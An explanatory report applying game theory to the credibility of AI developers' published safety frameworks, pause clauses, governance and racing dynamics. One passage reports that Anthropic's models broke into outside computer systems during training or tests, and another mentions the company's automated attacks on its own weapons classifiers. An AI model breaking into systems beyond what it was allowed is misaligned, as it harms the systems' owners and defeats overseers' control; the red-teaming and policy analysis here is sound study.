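# The credibility of published AI safety policies when competitors and regulators adapt

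## What AI safety policies promise, and who reacts to them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer specifies the safeguards it will apply to systems with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. These frameworks address rare and very large harms, such as those from biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical systems. Several include a promise to delay training or release until the safeguards are good enough.

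Competitors, governments, employees, customers and shareholders can respond to such a promise before the developer has to keep it. Their responses change how much the developer will lose by holding back when a dangerous model arrives. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offers a way to work out which promises a developer would still have reason to keep after others respond.

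Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish similar frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Both counts come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The report compares frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Most developers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made separate voluntary pledges.

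### The parts of a safety framework

A full framework has a capability threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard, a pause clause and a power to revise. Its core is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model reaches capability X, we will have safeguard Y in place or hold back". Chemical and biological weapons are a good example because nearly every developer covers them and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, sets out the company's position in detail.

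The capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do. Anthropic has two for these weapons. A model crosses the "non-novel" threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The "novel" threshold covers new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

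Developers use evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide this. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with the evidence on each threat, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, so the developer ordinarily judges its own work.

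A model can also look further from a threshold than it is if testers don't draw out its best performance. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that during the first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

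For the non-novel threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers; controls on who can be exempted from this screening; rewards for outsiders who find ways around it; and security measures against theft of the model. For the novel threshold, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, arguing that every developer should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would gain little from using or stealing the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

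Anthropic has at least tested its biological weapons classifiers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of the outsiders who had looked for flaws in those classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and counted the goal as met.

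A pause clause sets out what a company will do if a safeguard is not ready. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had a clear one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Version 3.4 has no promise to stop for the chemical and biological thresholds. Its remaining delay clauses apply to models that can automate AI research, and for other cases Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Even the older wording allowed some responses short of a full stop. In an earlier edition of the RSP, Anthropic said that if it could not implement the required ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level by other means.

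OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a blunter clause for the same danger. A model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful help to novices making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, then, OpenAI was promising to stop development without having worked out the conditions for resuming it.

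Finally, a company can revise its policy, so the firmness of a pause clause depends on the procedure for removing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The company must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Version 3.4 was the ninth in less than three years, and the one before it, in May 2026, had changed the novel-weapons threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have got a different impression.

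### The audiences

Rivals' reactions matter most for the theory. A competitor who believed that Anthropic would stop at a certain threshold might use the time to overtake it, or might feel safe enough to slow down as well. Competitors may also copy the less burdensome parts of a policy. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that its capability and safeguards reports parallel those in Anthropic's RSP, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. This is good evidence that developers read one another's policies, but weak evidence that they would wait for one another, since adopting a reporting format is far less of a sacrifice than accepting a delay.

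AI developers face pressure both from recruits who turn them down and from their own employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top". His account is first-hand, but as head of Anthropic he has reason to believe it, and he names no company that changed course. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practice whether or not it swayed them, which may mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic is at the same time drawing its rivals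 into a faster race for capability. Employees can apply pressure from inside a developer. At Anthropic, they can report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the Risk Reports without redactions.

A regulator who trusts a framework may leave the developer alone, or may require every developer by law to do the same. According to GovAI, frameworks have already served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. A business customer that takes a pause clause seriously has to allow for its supplier's next model arriving late. It might keep a second supplier, or it might pay more for a product that is less likely to cause a disaster. Amodei says that customers sometimes influence developers in the same way as recruits, but he gives no examples.

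Investors became a much larger audience in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Its prospectus ran to 335 pages, 93 of them on risks (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). One listed risk was that models might develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic wanted shareholders' money to build ever more autonomous systems, even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as notice to shareholders that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

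Investors who expect a company to carry out a costly pause should pay less for its shares, unless they think an accident would cost more. There is little evidence yet of how they react. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the price had been fluctuating since the listing, and one morning's trading is not enough to tell why it rose.

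### Two developers and one choice

In game theory, a player is anyone whose decision affects the outcome. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It counts everything the player cares about, so a developer's payoff can include fear of a catastrophe as well as revenue. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

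Suppose developers A and B are both close to a dangerous capability. Each must decide whether to hold back until its safeguards are ready or press on, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A presses on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by pressing on. If B presses on, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing on. A therefore does better by pressing on whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. Both press on and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the only Nash equilibrium, because in every other outcome at least one of them is holding back and would gain by pressing on instead. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's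 dilemma.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In a single round, only their order matters: a player does best by pressing on alone, followed by both holding back, then both pressing on, and does worst by holding back alone. The sizes of the numbers also matter when the players meet again or must guess each other's intentions.

Anthropic's stated reason for its 2026 rewrite concerns the 0 in the table. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic writes, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Its argument also considers the effects on the public, while the table shows payoffs only for A and B. An outcome worth 5 to one of them could be very bad for everyone else.

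### Strict, kept, or influential

People who argue about safety frameworks often treat three questions as one: whether a policy is strict, whether the developer will follow it, and whether it changes what others do.

Readers can judge how strict a policy is mostly from its text. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework requires the company to stop development at the critical level, while the top tier of NVIDIA's calls for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee. Developers typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk like those in aviation or nuclear power, so even firmly worded policies leave a good deal to judgement.

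Whether a developer will keep its policy depends on what it would have to give up at the time to do so, which is hard to judge from the policy's wording. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, and they cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies had fulfilled some measures and not others. Even a good compliance record may not mean much, since a lax policy is easy to keep.

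Even if A's promise to hold back is as strict as possible, A is certain to keep it, and B knows this, the promise does not influence B. B would get 3 by holding back and 5 by pressing on, so it presses on, as it would have without the promise, and A gets 0. The promise can influence B only if something changes B's payoffs. If customers, regulators or recruits punished a developer for pressing on alone, so that doing so was worth 2 instead of 5, B would do better to hold back when A does. B would still press on if it expected A to press on, because 1 is better than 0, so its choice would depend on whether it believed A's promise.

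## When a promise to hold back is believed

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain by giving up an option. One of his examples is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to one buyer and $10,000 to anyone else. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher if pressed. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would do better to walk away. The seller can work this out and takes the $16,000.

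The bet works only if the seller hears about it in time and the buyer can't cancel it. It is also risky, because if the seller has meanwhile committed to accepting nothing below $18,000, they lose a sale that would have suited them both.

For Schelling, threats and promises differ in when they have to be carried out. Someone who makes a threat says he will do something he would rather not do if the other side misbehaves. If the threat works, he never has to do it. When a promise works, the other side has done its part, and the person who made the promise has to do his. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper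 has something to use against him.

A pause clause is a promise that benefits the developer early, when recruits join or regulators leave it alone, but requires it to pause only later, if a model turns out to be dangerous.

### Time inconsistency

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that this problem also affects a government that wants only what is best for its citizens. Suppose a government announces that it will not build flood defences on a plain because it would be better if nobody lived there. If people expect the government to relent, they build houses there anyway. Once the houses are there, protecting them is the best policy, so the government builds the defences. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it was the best one to announce but is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out.

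In the general version of the model, people choose x₁ in the first period partly on the basis of the policy π₂ they expect in the second. A government that plans everything at the start accounts for π₂'s effect on x₁. A government that decides afresh in the second period ignores that effect, because x₁ has already happened. The two governments choose the same π₂ only if expectations of π₂ don't influence x₁, or if a small change in x₁ wouldn't affect the overall result.

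For a developer, x₁ is other people's trust and π₂ is the decision to hold back. Suppose a developer publishes a pause clause and being trusted is immediately worth 3 to it. There is then a 0.5 chance that one of its models crosses the threshold and triggers the clause. If that happens, the developer can hold back and gain nothing more, or press on and gain 4 minus a penalty F for breaking its promise.

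Backward induction means solving the last decision first and then working back to the start. When the trigger fires, the developer already has the 3 and keeps it either way, so only the 4 and the penalty F matter. It keeps the promise if F is at least 4 (assuming it keeps its word when the two choices are equally good). Everyone else can do the same calculation before deciding whether to trust the promise.

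| | Value of trust | Expected gain from pressing on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Promise with F of 4 or more | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Promise with F = 1 | 0 | 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The promise is worth making, because 3 exceeds 2. But with F = 1, others foresee that the developer would gain 3 by breaking the promise, so they don't believe it. The developer then does worse than if it had promised nothing, even if it was sincere when it published the policy. If others mistakenly believed the promise, the developer would get 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so a developer that doesn't mean to hold back has an incentive to sound as though it does.

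If g is the gain from pressing on, the promise is credible when F is at least g, and worth making when the value of trust exceeds g times the chance of the trigger. With these numbers, even a fully binding promise is worth making only if g is below 6. A penalty that was large enough when the policy was written can become too small as the developer's market grows. A developer that fears what its own model might do has a smaller g and may need little or no penalty, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has that fear.

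### Giving the decision to someone else

One way to make a promise credible is to hand the later decision to someone less tempted to break it. Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) shows how this could work for central banks. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to allow more, because unexpected inflation raises employment for a while. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff's remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But he also found that a banker who cared only about inflation would respond badly to shocks that threw people out of work.

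In the example, a delegate who gained only 1 from pressing on would keep the promise even with F = 1. But this works only if the delegate holds the decision when the trigger fires and the developer cannot take it back. Bennett McCallum, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), objected that delegation merely moves the problem, since a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to overrule its central bank.

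The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust look like Rogoff's delegates. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it intends the trustees to be independent, to have no financial interest in the outcome, and to include experts in AI safety and national security. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

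Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to train or release a model. But if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' systems create much of the risk anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which gives the Trust a veto. The veto is well placed, because a developer under competitive pressure would find that argument very tempting. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, which could include whether the argument played a large enough part for the veto to apply. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

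In other cases the trustees would have to work through the board. They cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they could elect directors willing to do so. That might take longer than training the model.

McCallum's objection also applies here. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He adds that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use their board majority against them. Until such a dispute arises, outsiders can't be sure how much of the decision Anthropic has given away.

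### Lawsuits, staff and money at stake

Schelling observed that companies benefit from the right to be sued. Nobody would lend money to a company or sign a contract with it if there were no way to hold it to its word. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a seriously misleading statement in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. Because of this liability, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article scathing about Anthropic's calls for caution, accepts that Anthropic did delay the start of a training run, as it told investors.

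Liability of this kind punishes false statements, not changes of plan. A company that says it will hold back, but also that its board may revise the policy, has not lied if the board later revises it. Anthropic promises in its current RSP to "strongly consider" a pause, and it would be even harder to prove that a company had failed to do that. The threat of lawsuits may also lead lawyers to weaken a promise before the company publishes it. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down in its prospectus how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety. Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks create separate penalties.

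The threat of lawsuits over accidents discourages a developer from pressing on, whatever it has promised. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it for harm caused by its models, CBS News reported. That threat might deter it from releasing a dangerous model, but not from taking a risk so large that the damages would exceed its assets.

Employees can penalize a developer for breaking its promise by exposing the breach or by resigning. Suppose the developer in the example faces a penalty of 5 only if someone exposes the breach. If the chance of exposure is one half, the expected penalty is 2.5, and the developer would still gain by breaking its promise. If well-informed staff raise the chance to nine tenths, the expected penalty is 4.5, and the developer would keep its promise.

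The RSP gives staff a choice of people to take complaints to, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member if the complaint is about that officer. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and to update the board on reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees quiet about safety. If a report proves accurate and serious, the company must tell the board, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

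Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show its unredacted Risk Reports to everyone with regular clearance. It may now give them a lightly redacted version instead. At least 200 people can still compare the full evidence with what the company does, but they may be a small minority, since Mowshowitz puts the company's headcount at about 5,300.

Resignations can embarrass a company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence. But a worried employee can resign only once, and doing so leaves one fewer person inside the company who might object.

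The most direct way for a developer to put money at stake would be to post a bond, a large sum that it would lose if it passed the threshold without the promised safeguards. The founders' shares also give them a great deal to lose, although they are not a bond. Each of the seven held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the closing price on November 30, each founder's shares were worth about $26 billion, before subtracting the cost of exercising any options included in the count, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $260 million. They would lose heavily if an accident ruined the company, but they could also lose heavily if a delay let a competitor overtake it, and nobody knows whether the shares give them more reason to press on or to hold back. Damage to its reputation would also penalize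 a developer that broke its promise, but the size of that penalty depends on what the developer expects from later dealings.

### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. If the new shareholders want the company to move faster, they have few means of forcing it to. Publicly sold shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote on general matters. A company owned by the founders has the other 50.1%, and according to the Los Angeles Times it will keep this until about three years after fewer than three founders remain.

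Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives them legal room to accept a costly delay, but it is a weak guarantee that they will, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, not the other people it is meant to protect.

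Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect it from theft (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). It had also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after its models broke into outside computer systems. The company warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). According to NDTV Profit, it also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even at shareholders' short-term expense.

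Anthropic has warned investors that safety might slow it down. These warnings make it easier for the company to hold back, since shareholders who bought after reading them would struggle to argue that a delay had misled them. But they don't increase the penalty for pressing on, because the warnings don't promise that Anthropic will slow down.

Other parts of the prospectus show why holding back would be expensive. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It has also agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of about $269 billion for computing power, largely regardless of how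 much it uses. These contracts are commitments in Schelling's sense, but they bind the company to growth. If Anthropic delayed new releases for long, it would still owe the money while its existing models fell behind competitors' models.

Anthropic could afford a short delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its listing. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would move the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Tech Trenches regards this as the same delay that Anthropic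 had disclosed in October.

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at that close, which forced index funds to buy. The delay is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders want than of how strong their promises are. Amodei presented it as holding the company to a higher standard, which a developer can do without a pause clause. He also argued that only legislation could make the whole industry comply.

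### Rigid rules and escape clauses

Removing a developer's option to continue would make its promise to hold back credible, but it could also leave the developer stuck with a bad rule. For example, a test might give a false alarm, or people might urgently need the model to defend against an attack.

Susanne Lohmann studied a similar choice in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints an independent central banker but can still overrule the banker if it accepts some loss. After a small shock, overruling isn't worth the loss, so the banker sticks to the strict policy. After a very large shock, overruling would be worth it, so the banker gives way just enough to prevent it. The government never uses this escape clause, but having it changes the banker's policy in an emergency.

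The same kind of escape clause can help the developer in the earlier example. Suppose that when the trigger fires, pressing on is worth 4 nine times out of ten, but one time in ten there is an emergency and it is worth 20. A developer that makes no promise expects 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.8. With an unbreakable promise it gets 3, which is only slightly better. If it can instead break the promise for a penalty of 6, it will hold back in the ordinary case and press on in the emergency, for an expected 3 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (20 − 6) = 3.7. Even if the escape clause reduced the value of being trusted from 3 to 2.8, the developer would still expect 3.5. However, the penalty has to be more than 4, or the developer would use the clause every time.

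A useful way to judge a developer's power to revise its own policy is to look at what would deter it from doing so. Anthropic would have to get its board's approval and face the embarrassment of publishing the change. Those obstacles might deter a trivial revision, but they are unlikely to deter one worth billions of dollars.

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos reached a different conclusion about emergencies in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). They consider a person who knows he will be tempted to overspend, but will later learn something about how much he really needs to spend, which nobody else can check. Under a fairly general condition on how likely the different levels of need are, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and let him choose freely above it. The minimum applies even when he claims the greatest need, since he would say the same if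 he had given in to temptation.

The disagreement depends largely on who can recognise an emergency. In Lohmann's model, the government and the central banker both see the shock. If only the developer knows whether its reasons for going ahead are good, the argument for a fixed minimum is stronger. Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections already sets such a minimum, while leaving the company free to change the details.

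### When others can't see clearly

Schelling's house buyer had to make sure the seller knew about the bet. Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a slight chance of misperception could make a commitment worthless. His argument can apply to the two developers from the first section, if pressing on alone is still worth 5 to A but only 2 to B.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
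|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A presses on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

B now does best by copying A. If they choose at the same time, A presses on regardless of what it expects B to do, so B presses on too, and each gets 1. If A moves first and B clearly sees A's choice, A can hold back, B will do the same, and each gets 3.

Now suppose B misreads A's move one time in a hundred. If B is certain that A will hold back, it will treat any sign to the contrary as a misreading and hold back regardless. But then A could press on without B reacting, and would get 5. A would therefore press on, so B would be wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random is for both to press on. Bagwell concludes that the advantage of moving first disappears completely, however small the chance of error.

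Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on ruling out random choices. In one equilibrium of the game above, A holds back 99% of the time. A sign that A is pressing on is then equally likely to be true or false, so B can't dismiss it and holds back about 49% of the time in response. When the sign shows A holding back, B always holds back too. A gets about 2.98, almost as much as if B could see A's choice perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that an equilibrium close to the perfect-visibility outcome always exists when the error is small enough, and they gave a theory of why players would settle on it.

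Developers probably don't decide at random whether to hold back, but the reply can be read more naturally as a point about uncertainty. In Bagwell's model, B ignores the evidence because it is already certain what A will do. Real competitors are rarely that sure of one another, so they have a reason to pay attention to what they see.

Large errors are a more serious problem. In this game, if B misreads A more than two times in seven, A can no longer gain by holding back, even if B follows every sign it sees. Anyone can read about the Trust's powers and the founders' votes in a public filing, so there is little room for error about those. Training schedules are much harder to observe. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.

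## How rivals react when one developer slows down

A competitor that believes a developer will hold back could slow down too, since nobody is about to overtake it. Or it could speed up to win the customers that the delayed model would have served.

### Complements and substitutes

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) classifies such reactions by how a firm's gain from acting a little more aggressively changes when its rival becomes more aggressive. The two firms' choices are strategic complements if the gain rises and strategic substitutes if it falls. Prices are usually complements, because a shop whose neighbour cuts prices often does best to cut its own. Quantities are usually substitutes. When one oil producer pumps more, the price falls, so another producer earns less from an extra barrel and pumps less.

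Let u(a, b) be developer A's payoff when it chooses caution level a and its rival B chooses b. Caution is a complement if ∂²u/∂a∂b is positive, meaning that more caution by B raises A's gain from being slightly more cautious itself. It is a substitute if the derivative is negative.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, B loses 1 by holding back if A presses on, because it gets 0 instead of 1. If A holds back, B loses 2 by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 5. A's caution increases B's loss from holding back, so A's caution and B's caution are substitutes. B presses on in either case, but a real developer in B's position also chooses how fast to go, and with payoffs like these A's pause would give it a reason to go faster.

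One developer's caution can make its rivals less careful (a substitute) or more careful (a complement), and real competition probably contains both effects. If customers won't wait for developer A's delayed model, its rival B gains more by releasing its own early. But if B was hurrying only because it feared that A would release first, A's pause removes the reason to hurry. A shared danger also pushes B to be more careful when A is. B gains little from caution if A is likely to cause a disaster that ruins everyone, and has more to protect once A becomes safer.

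### The stag hunt

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list five things that make a developer more willing to cooperate on safety: more trust that others will cooperate, more to gain if everyone does, less to lose by cooperating alone, less to gain by defecting alone, and a worse outcome if nobody cooperates. All but trust correspond to numbers in the payoff table. Suppose both developers fear an accident or a public backlash enough that pressing on alone is worth only 2 to each instead of 5.

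| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A presses on** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In this case, each developer does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which neither does. Both developers prefer the first.

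The two developers can still end up in the worse equilibrium, where both press on. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A expects 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from pressing on, so it should hold back only if q is more than one half. If holding back alone were worth −1 instead of 0, q would have to be more than two thirds. A credible pause clause is far more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt B will hold back if it is confident that A will, even without a penalty or treaty.

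*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects that case. One of its objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. That could not happen in a true prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent races whatever the other side does. The objection therefore depends on the opponent's payoffs being more like those of a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Outsiders can't observe a developer's payoffs, and its chief executive may not be sure of them either.

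### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of an AI race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

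A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins safely when e = 0, but regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team's safety level matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so each unit of extra safety is worth 1/n but lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ. Losing reduces the team's payoff by es, from s if it wins to (1 − e)s if a rival does. The team therefore chooses s = μ/(ne), where the gain equals the loss, or full safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 1, this gives the following results.

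| Teams | Enmity | Safety level chosen | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Adding more teams raises the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to benefit from its own safety work. More enmity between teams also raises it because each team minds losing more. The danger is lower when the teams' capabilities are far apart, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins.

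When every team knows the others' capabilities, a runner-up that trails by Δ can overtake a leader with safety level s by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so it overtakes if es is greater than Δ. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety level down to Δ/e. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the average gap is one third, so the average probability of disaster is 67%, up from 50% when nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is higher because a leader that sees a rival just behind it has to give up nearly all of its safety, while a team that doesn't know its position chooses a moderate level.

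The results have exceptions. If enmity is low (0.1) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win.

In the model, a leader that is more careful than its position allows can lose the race but still lower the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead at full enmity. It would normally choose a safety level of 0.2, and the risk would be 80%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just under 0.4. The risk would then fall to about 60%, because the leader's caution would let its rival be safer too and still win. The leader has no reason to do this, since at full enmity it gains nothing from a rival's victory.

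In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager re-examined the effect of information using a model in which a small lead improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They found that learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because teams take fewer risks when they discover that they are far apart and more when they discover that they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is nearly decisive.

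*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes harms that the simple model omits. An intense race would take time and people away from safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy, which would weaken public debate about the risks.

### Developers who can change speed

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to its rivals. Later models let developers adjust. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) describes a race in which a developer must weigh what it might learn about a risky technology by waiting against the chance that a rival goes first.

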